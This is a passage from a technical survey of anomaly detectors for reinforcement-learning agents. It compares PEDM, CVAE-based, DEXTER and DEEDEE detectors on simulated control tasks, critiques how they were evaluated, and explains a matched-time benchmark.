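| 4 | 9.72 | −2.98 | 0.00040 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 9.68 | −3.08 | 0.00340 | 0.171 |

For network 1 under normal gravity, the error is (0.01² + 0.04²)/2 = 0.00085. The score is the smallest error in that column, 0.0004 from network 4. Under half gravity the score is 0.107, about 270 times as high. The networks make their samples before the outcome is known, so the samples are the same in both cases, and a score based only on their spread would be the same too.

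If gravity rises by 5%, the velocity becomes −3.05 and the height 9.695. By chance, network 3's sample nearly matches this outcome, so the score is 0.0000125, lower than under normal gravity. A single step isn't enough to detect a change smaller than the normal spread of the samples. Over many steps the predictions would miss in the same direction, but squaring the errors removes their direction.

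### Severe and minor disturbances

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on CartPole and three robot tasks: HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Reacher (an arm that moves to a target) and Pusher (an arm that pushes an object). They used five kinds of disturbance, one at a time:

- multiplying the mass of every body part by a constant
- multiplying the policy's action by a constant before it took effect
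- adding a constant to the action
- adding random noise to the action
- pushing with a constant external force on the pole, the runner's front foot or the arm's forearm.

Each disturbance began at a random time and lasted until the end of the episode. "Minor" versions changed the original values by 1% and "severe" ones by up to 100%. The experimenters chose severe values that visibly affected the policy without ruining it.

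Minor disturbances changed the agents' reward by at most 1%, and no detector found them reliably. PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because the agents still performed their tasks. The table gives the AUROC for severe disturbances. KNN measures the distance to the most similar clean data, and LSTM is another recurrent predictor. A plus sign marks versions that also use the action.

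| Detector | CartPole | Reacher | HalfCheetah | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| KNN+ | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| LSTM+ | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

PEDM's lead is large on CartPole and Reacher, but KNN+ matches it on HalfCheetah and comes close on Pusher. KNN+ uses no neural network. It stores clean combinations of state, action and next state and looks for the nearest ones to each new one.

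Some of PEDM's lead on CartPole probably comes from how the experiment compared steps. The cart and pole move briefly at the start of an episode and then stay almost still. This opening movement makes up little of the clean data, so detectors that look for rare data give it a high anomaly score, sometimes higher than the later disturbance. The experiment compared disturbed steps with earlier steps of the same episode, which put those detectors at a disadvantage, and some of them scored well below 0.5. Mittag and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 with a matched-time comparison, in which PEDM still beat the older detectors, but narrowly.

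The scores in the RIQN row may also be too low. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce RIQN's original results, and Danesh and Fern had measured scores between 0.78 and 0.87, though with different changes in dynamics. For sensor faults, Haider and colleagues compared PEDM with published RIQN averages of 0.91 to 0.95, and PEDM was better in three environments and worse in four. Danesh and Fern's results table lists higher RIQN scores than those averages in six of the seven environments. But it also lists a perfect average over all four sensor faults in three environments, which doesn't fit with their finding that slow drift was clearly harder to detect. It is unclear from these experiments which detector is better at finding sensor faults.

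PEDM detected random sensor noise almost perfectly in all seven environments. Slow drift was much harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.57 on CartPole and 0.63 on Walker, a two-legged robot. Each drifting reading differs only slightly from the one before, so one-step predictions remain nearly correct.

#### Why sampling beat likelihood

The same five networks can produce other scores. The variance of the samples did worst, for the reason the falling craft illustrates. The likelihood, which is the probability the networks assigned to the actual next state, might be a more natural choice. It worked about as well as sampling on CartPole (0.95 compared with 0.96) but less well on HalfCheetah (0.84 compared with 0.93).

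Haider and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of features, which is 5 on CartPole and 23 on HalfCheetah. With many features, even normal states can have very low likelihoods, and a tiny error can reduce them much further. If a network predicts one feature with a standard deviation of 0.001 and is wrong by 0.01, the outcome is ten standard deviations away and the log-likelihood drops by 50, while the squared error is only 0.0001. With more features, the network has more chances to be overconfident about one of them.

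#### More clean data, fewer alarms

AUROC does not require a threshold, but an operator has to choose one. Haider and colleagues tried setting it to the highest score in the five held-out clean episodes, 1.5 times that score, and the average score. Using the highest score gave an F1 of 0.92 on CartPole, 0.82 on Reacher and 0.75 on Pusher, but 0.60 on HalfCheetah, which is less than the roughly 0.67 that flagging every step would give.

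HalfCheetah's five episodes were 1,000 steps each, giving 5,000 steps, compared with 750 or 1,000 for the other tasks. A larger sample is more likely to include an extreme score, and a single extreme score can raise the threshold. With this rule, collecting more clean data therefore makes the detector less sensitive. Using the average instead improved HalfCheetah's result to 0.83 but reduced CartPole's to 0.62. A percentile would avoid the problem because it stabilizes as data accumulate.

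### Reconstructing transitions, with a claimed guarantee

Prashant and colleagues use reconstruction of the next state instead of prediction. Their detector has five conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs). In each, an encoder uses the current state to compress the next state into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the next state from the code and the current state. Training favours accurate reconstructions and penalises codes that stray far from a standard normal distribution. This penalty limits how much information the code can carry, so the decoder has to rely on what usually follows the current state. It should therefore rebuild common transitions well and rare ones badly. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the rebuilt state and the actual one. The networks don't receive the action, on the assumption that the frozen policy always takes the same action in a given state.

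Unlike PEDM, a CVAE takes the next state as input and then reconstructs it. If the latent code carries too much information, the network may accurately reconstruct any next state, including one that normal physics would never produce. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) criticise the method as sensitive to reconstruction quality and to errors in the model's assumptions.

#### Which error rate the calibration controls

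Prashant and colleagues claim, without proof, that the detector catches at least 1 − δ of anomalies. They set the threshold at the δ quantile of the pooled errors of all five networks on clean transitions, and the detector raises an alarm only when all five errors reach that threshold.

The calibration determines how often clean transitions cause an alarm. If δ = 0.05, the calibration set is large, and new clean transitions are exchangeable with it, then an error falls below the threshold 5% of the time, averaged over the five networks. The alarm stays silent if at least one of the five errors is below the threshold. This happens at least 5% of the time, when all five errors always fall below it on the same transitions, and at most 5 × 5% = 25% of the time, when no two ever do. The alarm therefore sounds on 75% to 95% of clean transitions.

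Even if every network's errors tend to be at least as large on anomalies as on clean data, the same calculation guarantees detecting only 75% of anomalies. A detector that raised an alarm at random on 75% of steps would detect the same share.

The likely cause is a reversed score. Prashant and colleagues first describe a general conformal recipe in which familiar data get high scores, so rejecting everything below the δ quantile rejects a share δ of clean data. With reconstruction error, familiar data get low scores instead. Their algorithm reverses the comparison but still uses the δ quantile, when it should use the 1 − δ quantile. With that change, the detector would limit false alarms on clean transitions to about δ, given exchangeability, but would not guarantee that it caught any particular share of anomalies.

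#### The reported 17% improvement

This problem does not affect the main experimental results, because AUROC covers all thresholds. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four environments. Half were unaltered, a quarter had random changes to the actions, and a quarter had altered physics. The table gives the average AUROC for altered actions and physics. DEXTER, a detector by Nasvytis and colleagues, uses statistics of the observations over time.

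| Environment | CVAE detector | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

The reported improvement of up to 17% is relative and comes from LunarLander, where the CVAE detector's AUROC of 0.762 is 17.6% higher than PEDM's 0.648. DEXTER scored slightly higher than PEDM there, and the improvement over DEXTER is 16%, or about 0.105 in AUROC. On Ant, the CVAE detector is only 0.015 ahead of PEDM. These scores are averages, and for altered actions alone, DEXTER was best in every environment except LunarLander.

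PEDM's AUROC on CartPole was 0.96 in tests by Haider and colleagues but 0.691 in tests by Prashant and colleagues. The two groups used different policies and faults. Prashant and colleagues also drew the altered values at random from ranges that included the normal ones. For example, LunarLander's gravity is normally −10, and their altered values could be anything from −0.1 to −12. Some "anomalous" episodes may therefore have been almost normal, which would reduce every detector's score.

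Prashant and colleagues also tested detectors on states that are rare in training, with the physics unchanged. On LunarLander, the CVAE detector had an AUROC of 0.852, and the value-network uncertainty method of Sedlmeier and colleagues had 0.850. On Pendulum, the value-network method did better, with 0.823 against 0.797. The test left out PEDM and DEXTER because neither was designed for it.

### When the error misleads

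A large prediction error can mean that something is wrong or that the transition was hard to predict. Mittag and colleagues list several possible causes of such errors in normal operation: the same state and action can lead to quite different outcomes, the model may be too small, or the effects of an action may be hard to learn. During a landing, for example, the craft's velocity changes abruptly when a leg touches the ground, so a slight error in the predicted moment of contact produces a large error in the predicted velocity. A normal landing may therefore score higher than a moderate change of gravity in mid-air. Faulty sensors also produce large errors, as in the noise tests, so an operator can't tell from the score alone whether to inspect the sensors or the engine.

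PEDM's samples reduce this problem but do not remove it. The networks predict wide distributions for noisy transitions, and with a single feature, one of 1,000 samples will usually land very close to a normal outcome. Pusher's state has 20 features. Even if they varied independently and the model were perfect, the nearest of 1,000 samples would typically miss a normal outcome by about 0.8 standard deviations per feature. If the features of one normal transition had ten times the standard deviation of another's, it would then score about 100 times as high. The threshold has to allow for the noisiest normal transitions, so an anomaly during a calm part of the episode can remain below it. Mittag and colleagues tried to correct for this with a second model that predicts backwards in time, but found no improvement in detection.

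A small error can be misleading too. Suppose somebody moves the lander far to one side of the area it flew over in training. The physics there is the same, so a good dynamics model may predict every step correctly even though the policy can't reach the pad. Mittag and colleagues tried to address this by adding a second score for how unusual the state and action were, and again found no improvement. But all four faults in that comparison (noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator) also disturbed the transitions, so they were a poor test of a score meant for an agent that is in the wrong place but otherwise behaving normally. A network may also predict badly in unfamiliar states, in which case the error rises anyway. How often this happens depends on how well the network generalizes, which can't be determined from clean data.

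Some changes can't be detected until the agent does something that depends on them. While the lander's main engine is off, for example, its transitions are the same whether or not the engine still works. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets the agent experiment. In a new environment, the agent searches for a sequence of actions whose results differ as much as possible from those in the most similar training environments. If the new environment's results form a separate cluster, the agent classifies it as unfamiliar. After training with robots of different mass, the agent learned to test gravity by letting itself fall, since the speed of a fall doesn't depend on mass. With a simulated three-fingered robot, it detected every change in how often the sensors updated and raised no false alarms, but with the walking robots it often missed changes when gravity was still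 close to 9.8. It did better than a baseline that fitted probabilistic networks to the old and new environments and compared them. However, experiments take time and may be dangerous, since a real spacecraft, for example, can't switch off its engines near the ground to test whether gravity has changed.

One-step detectors also miss patterns that appear only over longer periods, such as errors that are individually small but keep the same sign. Aljaafari and colleagues make this criticism of prediction-error methods in general, though it applies more to PEDM than to RIQN, which has a memory. Nasvytis and colleagues designed tests with time-correlated noise, and DEXTER outperformed the existing detectors on them. In the LunarLander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, even PEDM had difficulty detecting delayed observations and faults that affect only one action.

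The size of the error also doesn't indicate how much harm a change will do. Haider and colleagues point out that the dynamics could in theory change drastically without affecting the reward, and they left such cases out of their tests. In a later study, *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher, Herd and colleagues (2024) compared several detectors and found it difficult to separate harmless changes from potentially unsafe ones. They also found that standard evaluations can be misleading, depending on how the experimenter defines an unknown situation. If every change of gravity counts as an anomaly, a detector that ignores harmless changes scores worse, even though an operator might prefer it.

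## Time-series statistics of the agent's observations

A faulty sensor can produce a long run of related errors, each too small for a one-step detector to detect. DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations) is designed to find such runs by comparing statistics of the last few observations with the same statistics from clean episodes. It does not predict the next state or use the agent's actions.

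### Noise that carries over

Earlier tests mostly imitated sensor faults with independent noise, where each step gets a new random error unrelated to the last one. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that the errors from many real faults are related from step to step. For example, dust on a robot's camera lens distorts every frame in a similar way until somebody wipes it off. Independent noise is also easier for one-step detectors to catch than slowly changing errors, because it makes the readings jump between steps.

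To produce such errors, they use an autoregressive process, in which each error keeps part of an earlier one. The first-order formula is

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where Yₜ is the error at step t, εₜ is fresh independent noise and φ is the share that carries over. A two-step version, Yₜ = φYₜ₋₂ + εₜ, carries over the error from two steps earlier, so neighbouring errors remain unrelated. The table applies both formulas to the same invented fresh noise, starting from zero, with φ = 0.95 (the value in the paper's own illustration).

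| Step | Fresh noise | One-step error | Two-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.89 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

At step 5, for example, the one-step error is 0.95 × 0.89 − 0.40 = 0.45. The error stays positive at every step, even though the fresh noise is negative at two of them.

In the ARNO scenario (autoregressive noised observation), the simulator computes the next state normally and adds the error only to the agent's observation, which makes this a sensory anomaly. In ARNS (autoregressive noised state), the simulator adds the error to the current state before computing the next one, so the error changes the dynamics. A simpler test, ARTS, has no task and gives the detector a single stream of noise.

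Nasvytis and colleagues trained each policy with independent noise, at three sizes that reduced its reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%. Each test episode began with this noise, which became correlated at a random step but stayed the same size, so a detector could not succeed just by detecting the presence of noise. With φ = 0.95, carrying errors over from one step to the next makes the noise 3.2 times as large unless the experimenter shrinks the fresh noise to 31% of its former size. The paper does not describe this adjustment, but PEDM's results suggest that it was made. PEDM, which compares sampled predictions with the actual next state, performed at chance in ARTS, and it would very likely have detected a threefold increase in noise.

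### From ten readings to one score

DEXTER keeps a sliding window of the last ten observations and treats each state dimension, such as the lander's height, as a separate series. The tsfresh software library then computes 794 features for each series, including the minimum, the median, the number of peaks, the strength of different frequencies, and how strongly the readings correlate with those one or more steps earlier. Nasvytis and colleagues wanted a broad set of features not tailored to any particular fault. Many of the features overlap, though, because all 794 are computed from the same ten numbers.

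To judge whether a set of features is unusual, DEXTER fits one isolation forest per state dimension to the features of clean windows, as shown in Nasvytis and colleagues' pseudocode. An isolation forest is a collection of random trees that relies on unusual points being easy to separate from the rest. To build a tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of clean windows, picks a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It then splits each part in the same way.

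Suppose a feature's clean values all lie between 1 and 2, except for a single 10. The first cut on this feature isolates the 10 if it falls between 2 and 10, which has a probability of 8/9. A value in the crowd takes many more cuts to isolate. In deployment, a new window follows the existing cuts down every tree. If it passes h cuts on average, the usual score is

2^(−h/c),

where c is the average number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 windows. A window that passes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that passes only 4 scores 0.76. Since the cuts all lie within the range of the clean data, a new value of 1,000 would follow the same path as a new value of 10. The score therefore stops rising once a feature has left the clean range.

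The final anomaly score is the average over all dimensions, so on LunarLander it would combine the scores of eight forests.

### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

One slightly high score means little, but a long run of them probably means something. A version called DEXTER+C adds them up with CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which Danesh and Fern also used for their alarms. If Aₜ is DEXTER's score at step t and Ā is its average on clean data, the running total is

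Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā).

The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ. In this invented run, Ā is 0.50, τ is 0.20 and a fault begins at step 4.

| Step | Score | Deviation from 0.50 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.57 | +0.07 | 0.18 |
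| 7 | 0.54 | +0.04 | 0.22 |

The alarm comes at step 7. A rule that looked at each score separately, with a threshold of 0.60, would have missed the fault.

Nasvytis and colleagues calibrate the threshold τ on the highest total in each clean episode, aiming for alarms in 1% of them. Their published procedure resets negative totals to zero in deployment but not during calibration. Resets can raise a total but never lower it, so the threshold comes out too low. In the first three steps above, the highest total is 0.03 with resets and 0.01 without. If the clean scores fluctuated independently around their average, a long episode would have about a 2% chance of a false alarm instead of 1%.

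The version of CUSUM in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark also subtracts a small allowance at every step, which pulls the total back towards zero in normal operation. DEXTER+C has no such allowance, so in a deployment much longer than the calibration episodes, random fluctuations would eventually push its total over any threshold.

### Results on correlated noise

Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER with PEDM and two changepoint detectors from statistics, OCD and a method by Hock Peng Chan. Changepoint detectors look for the moment when a stream of data changes. The AUROC values below are averages over all noise sizes and both kinds of correlation. The last two columns give the average number of steps to an alarm, with CUSUM added to PEDM in the same way. A missed anomaly counts as the full episode, about 200 steps.

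| Test | OCD | Chan | PEDM | DEXTER | Steps, PEDM+C | Steps, DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (ARTS) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 200 | 24 |
| Observations, CartPole | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 146 | 17 |
| Observations, Acrobot | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 165 | 20 |
| Observations, Reacher | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 109 | 79 |
| Dynamics, CartPole | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 58 | 26 |
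| Dynamics, Reacher | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 197 | 136 |

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 individual tests. It did much worse on Reacher, the simulated arm, than on CartPole and Acrobot. Nasvytis and colleagues left out Acrobot with noisy dynamics because noise in the state tended to increase the agent's reward there, so they couldn't define noise sizes by how much reward the agent lost.

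PEDM's results on Reacher show the limits of one-step detection. With noisy observations, it averaged 0.84 when the errors were correlated one step apart but 0.50 when they were correlated two steps apart. PEDM only compares neighbouring observations, and in the two-step case neighbouring errors are as unrelated as in independent noise.

On Reacher, the changepoint detectors nearly always raised an alarm in the first few steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suspect that Reacher's many noisy readings made changes in the mean hard to identify. The arm's movement towards its target also changes the mean, even when there is no fault. The detectors' settings may also have contributed. They allowed an average of one false alarm per episode length of normal data, which is far looser than DEXTER+C's target of false alarms in 1% of episodes.

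According to an appendix, every AUROC in the paper is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. If a detector's scores fall when the anomaly starts, giving an AUROC of 0.2, the table shows 0.8. An operator could use such a detector only if they knew in advance that low scores signal an anomaly. PEDM's 0.84 may have been flipped in this way, because one-step correlation makes successive readings more alike and easier to predict, which would lower its scores. However, PEDM+C reacts only to high scores, and it detected this noise after about 20 steps. The paper gives no measured false-alarm rates for either CUSUM detector, so it is unclear how many early alarms were due to chance.

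### Doing better on smaller faults

Nasvytis and colleagues also ran both detectors on the disturbances that Haider and colleagues designed for PEDM, such as altered masses and pushes. On severe disturbances, PEDM averaged 0.96 on CartPole and 0.89 on Reacher, while DEXTER averaged 0.62 and 0.68. On minor ones, DEXTER averaged 0.75 and 0.73, and PEDM 0.65 and 0.64. Nasvytis and colleagues had expected this pattern because DEXTER needs time to fill its window, and they suggest combining the two detectors.

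The slow window may explain why PEDM is better at detecting severe disturbances, but not why DEXTER detected severe disturbances less well than minor ones, which hardly affected the agents. Drift within the episode could explain DEXTER's result, because detectors of rare data tend to give high scores to CartPole's brief opening movement. If this effect alone produced an AUROC of 0.25, the table would show 0.75. A severe disturbance would raise the later scores and bring the figure back towards 0.5.

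This explanation is unproven. Mittag and colleagues found no significant drift in DEXTER's scores on clean episodes, but their six environments did not include CartPole or Reacher. When they compared scores at matched timesteps, PEDM ranked above DEXTER.

### DEEDEE and its two features

DEXTER's features are expensive. In the tests by Mittag and colleagues, it took a median of 18 milliseconds to score one transition, about 80 times as long as PEDM. In October 2025, Aljaafari and colleagues published DEEDEE, which keeps DEXTER's ten-step window, separate isolation forests and averaging, but replaces the 794 features with two. For a window of readings x₁, …, x_w from one state dimension, they are the mean and a kernel similarity:

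x̄ = (1/w) Σ xᵢ

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), with d = Σ (x_w − xᵢ)² over the earlier readings i = 1, …, w − 1.

The similarity is high when the latest reading is close to the earlier ones, and the kernel width σ determines how quickly it falls as the readings move apart. Aljaafari and colleagues set the multiplier s to 1.5, but its value makes no difference, because multiplying a feature by a constant scales an isolation forest's cuts by the same constant.

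A window of four readings shows how the features complement each other. With s = 1.5 and σ = 1, the readings 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 have a mean of 1.0 and a similarity of 1.47. If the last reading jumps to 2.0, the mean rises only to 1.25, but the similarity falls to 0.07. If all four readings are too high by 1, the similarity stays at 1.47 and the fault shows only in the mean, which rises to 2.0.

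Both features depend on correlation in the noise, although Aljaafari and colleagues write that neither is related to time and leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise. The forests can use a change in either feature. For a steady quantity with independent noise of variance v, the expected value of d in a window of ten readings is 18v, because each of the nine differences contributes 2v. With one-step correlation of 0.95 and the same variance, d falls to about 4v, and the mean of the window varies about 2.9 times as widely because neighbouring errors no longer cancel out. Two-step correlation affects both features less, with d at about 11v and the mean varying 2.1 times as widely as with independent noise.

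Aljaafari and colleagues timed how long five detectors took to fit on the same graphics card, using 45 episodes of 100 steps each from Pusher, another simulated arm. DEEDEE took 2.17 seconds, PEDM 4 minutes, Chan's method 6 minutes, OCD 15 minutes and DEXTER 20 minutes. DEXTER took about 550 times as long as DEEDEE, close to the roughly 600-fold saving the paper reports.

### DEEDEE's accuracy claims

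The next table averages the AUROC values in DEEDEE's results. "Disturbances" are those of Haider and colleagues, both minor and severe.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations, CartPole | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Noisy observations, Reacher | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Noisy dynamics, CartPole | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Noisy dynamics, Reacher | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Disturbances, Pusher | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
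| Disturbances, Reacher | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

DEEDEE's clearest gains over DEXTER are on Reacher with correlated noise. Aljaafari and colleagues state that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but their table shows 11 wins. The exception is Reacher with strong noise and one-step correlation, where PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. Aljaafari and colleagues also count seven wins over DEXTER in these tests, but one of the seven is a tie at 0.93.

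The reported average gain of about 5 percentage points matches DEEDEE's lead over DEXTER on noisy observations. DEEDEE leads by 9 points on noisy dynamics, but trails slightly on Pusher's disturbances and by 5 points on Reacher's. Its average lead over all 44 tests is 2.6 points.

Part of the deficit on Reacher probably comes from a copying error. DEEDEE's table lists DEXTER at 0.85 and 0.88 for altered body mass on Reacher, but Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. The same 0.85 and 0.88 appear in the table for altered body mass on Pusher. Apart from the two Reacher values, the older detectors' results on CartPole and Reacher match those in DEXTER's paper to the second decimal. Aljaafari and colleagues probably copied them from that paper, in which case DEEDEE and the older detectors were not tested on the same episodes.

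The disturbance results are also suspiciously uniform. On Pusher, DEEDEE scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of ten tests, regardless of the disturbance's type or severity. On Reacher, all ten of its scores were 0.65, 0.72 or 0.73. Severe disturbances should be easier to detect than minor ones. Anomaly scores that drift during every episode, disturbed or not, could produce this pattern, and the experiment had no undisturbed episodes with which to rule this out.

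#### What data did DEEDEE learn from?

The paper is unclear about whether DEEDEE was trained on anomaly-free data. It describes a procedure for generating episodes in which an anomaly starts partway through and lasts to the end, then says that all detectors were trained on 45 episodes "generated according to this procedure". Taken literally, this means that the training episodes contained anomalies and that the isolation forests were fitted to anomalous windows as if they were normal.

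Loose wording is more likely, though the text is ambiguous. The evaluation follows DEXTER's, and Nasvytis and colleagues chose isolation forests because they had no anomalous data to train on. Contaminated training data would also tend to make anomalies harder to detect, so it wouldn't explain DEEDEE's good results.

The kernel width, σ, is a more serious concern. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned it on "a cross-validation set of 100 episodes" without saying whether those episodes contained anomalies or how they judged each value. If they chose the value with the best AUROC, the episodes must have contained labelled anomalies. DEEDEE would then have had an advantage that an operator with only clean data lacks, especially if the anomalies were of the same kind as those in the tests. The test set also had 100 episodes, and the paper does not say that the two sets were separate. Aljaafari and colleagues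 list the need for tuning as a limitation and suggest alternatives, including Silverman's rule of thumb, which sets the width from the spread of the data and would need only clean episodes.

### Broken relations between sensors

DEXTER and DEEDEE both examine each state dimension separately, so they can miss a fault that appears only in the relationship between two readings. Suppose a craft has two altimeters that normally agree, and one starts to report plausible heights from a different flight. Each series still rises and falls normally, so neither isolation forest gives an unusual score, and the average of the two scores is normal too. Even Mahalanobis distance would detect the disagreement, because it uses the covariance of the two heights.

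Averaging also weakens the signal from a fault in a single sensor. If one forest's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the others don't change, the average over 8 dimensions rises by about 0.04. Over the 45 dimensions of Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, it rises by less than 0.007. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and Nasvytis and colleagues name features that span several dimensions as future work. Neither group tested noise correlated across sensors.

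The correlation-break fault in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues comes closer to such a test. It picks some of the sensors and shuffles each one's readings over time, which preserves the range and frequency of the values but breaks their relation to the other sensors. In their later comparison, DEXTER scored lower than PEDM on this fault in all five environments tested. The gap was small on LunarLander (0.886 against 0.932) and much larger on Humanoid (0.757 against 0.957).

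But shuffling also destroys the order of the readings within each sensor, which DEXTER's features can detect, so its scores on this fault probably overstate how well it detects broken relations between sensors. A test of these relations alone would replace one sensor's readings with the same sensor's readings from another clean episode, in their original order. Every forest would then receive only normal windows, and DEXTER and DEEDEE should do little better than chance. A dynamics model that predicts all the readings together could still detect that the substituted readings did not follow from the rest.

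## Fifteen detectors retested against clean episodes

A common way to test a detector is to start a fault partway through an episode and check whether the anomaly scores are higher afterward than before. Danesh and Fern did this in 2021, computing an AUROC for each test episode and averaging the results. Haider et al. and Nasvytis et al. used the same kind of comparison. This method is flawed because a detector whose scores rise during every episode, with or without a fault, will appear to detect the fault.

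An extreme example is a detector whose score is just the current step number. It uses no information about the agent, but it gets a perfect AUROC of 1 in every episode because the steps after the fault always have higher numbers than the steps before it. Starting the fault at a random time, as Nasvytis and colleagues did, doesn't change this result.

Real scores drift too, for example when prediction errors grow around a landing. Mittag and colleagues measured the effect in July 2026 with OOD-RL-Bench, which tests eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander. In November, they extended the tests to fifteen detectors and six environments.

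Timing can also distort results on other benchmarks. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that many anomalies in some well-known Yahoo and NASA datasets come near the end, perhaps because machines often run until they fail, so an algorithm that always flags the last point would often be right. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with simulated robot arms, where failed attempts run until the time limit and successful ones end early. In one set of tasks, elapsed time alone identified every failure, with false alarms on only 10.1% of successes. When they compared attempts only up to the length of the shortest one at the same task, the AUROC for elapsed time fell to 0.500.

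### Matched-time comparison

Mittag and colleagues pair each faulty episode with a clean episode, which has the same random seed but no fault. They then compare a detector's scores after the fault begins with its scores at the same timesteps in the clean episode. In this invented example, detectors A and B score the clean episode identically, and the fault in the other episode starts at step 4.

| Step | Clean twin, A and B | Faulty episode, A | Faulty episode, B |
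|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

For both detectors, every score in the faulty episode from step 4 onwards is higher than every earlier score, so the AUROC within that episode is 1. The matched-time AUROC compares the four faulty scores with the twin's four scores from steps 4 to 7, which makes 16 pairs. Detector A's faulty score is higher in 8 of them, giving an AUROC of 0.5, so A has detected nothing. Detector B's faulty score is higher in 14, giving 0.875.

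B's scores are exactly 0.10 above the twin's at every step, but its AUROC is below 1 because the calculation pools the matched steps. B's 0.30 at step 4 is therefore also compared with the twin's 0.31 and 0.35 at steps 6 and 7. Drift can no longer be mistaken for detection, but it can still hide a real fault. A detector that subtracted the normal drift first would have an AUROC of 1 here.

For sensor faults, the clean twin is the unedited recording. For engine and physics faults, the experimenters run the simulator again without the fault. The two flights may then diverge, and a damaged craft may still be in the air after its twin has landed. The comparison therefore includes the fault's later consequences, as Mittag and colleagues intend. This comparison can only be used to test detectors, since a deployed agent has no clean twin.

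### Eight detectors on LunarLander

In the July study, Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector on 30 clean episodes and tested it on 20 episodes for each fault. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault started a third of the way through. To measure drift, they also scored clean episodes as if a fault had started at that point. A detector without drift should score about 0.5 on this check.

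| Detector | Within-episode AUROC, no fault | Matched-time AUROC, real faults |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.675 | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | 0.642 | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | 0.376 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | 0.457 | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.812 | 0.539 |
| CUSUM | 0.637 | 0.495 |

PEDM, which compares sampled predictions with the actual next state, came first. The time-series detector uses simple statistics of recent readings, and the kernel density detector gives high scores to states with few clean states nearby. The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each state and uses the reconstruction error as its score.

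The Lyapunov detector finds the clean stretch of trajectory most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two move apart. With the within-episode comparison, its average AUROC on real faults was 0.901, close to PEDM's 0.935. With matched times it fell to 0.539, barely better than chance. Its AUROC of 0.812 on clean episodes suggests that most of its apparent success came from drift. Drift can also make a detector look worse, as with the kernel density detector, whose scores usually fell during clean episodes, so a within-episode comparison would understate its ability.

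Mittag and colleagues also report a simpler correction, which subtracts the AUROC on clean episodes from the AUROC on faulty ones and adds 0.5. This would give the Lyapunov detector 0.589 and PEDM 0.760. PEDM's figure is well below its matched-time 0.874 because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and the effects of drift and a real fault are not additive.

#### Easy and hard faults

The next table gives the best detector for each fault, with its matched-time AUROC and its false-positive rate when it catches 95% of anomalous steps.

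| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Every reading gains a random error | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Missing readings | Random readings become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Correlation break | Some sensors' readings change order | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more widely | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 |
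| Scaled dynamics | Every change of state is too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 |
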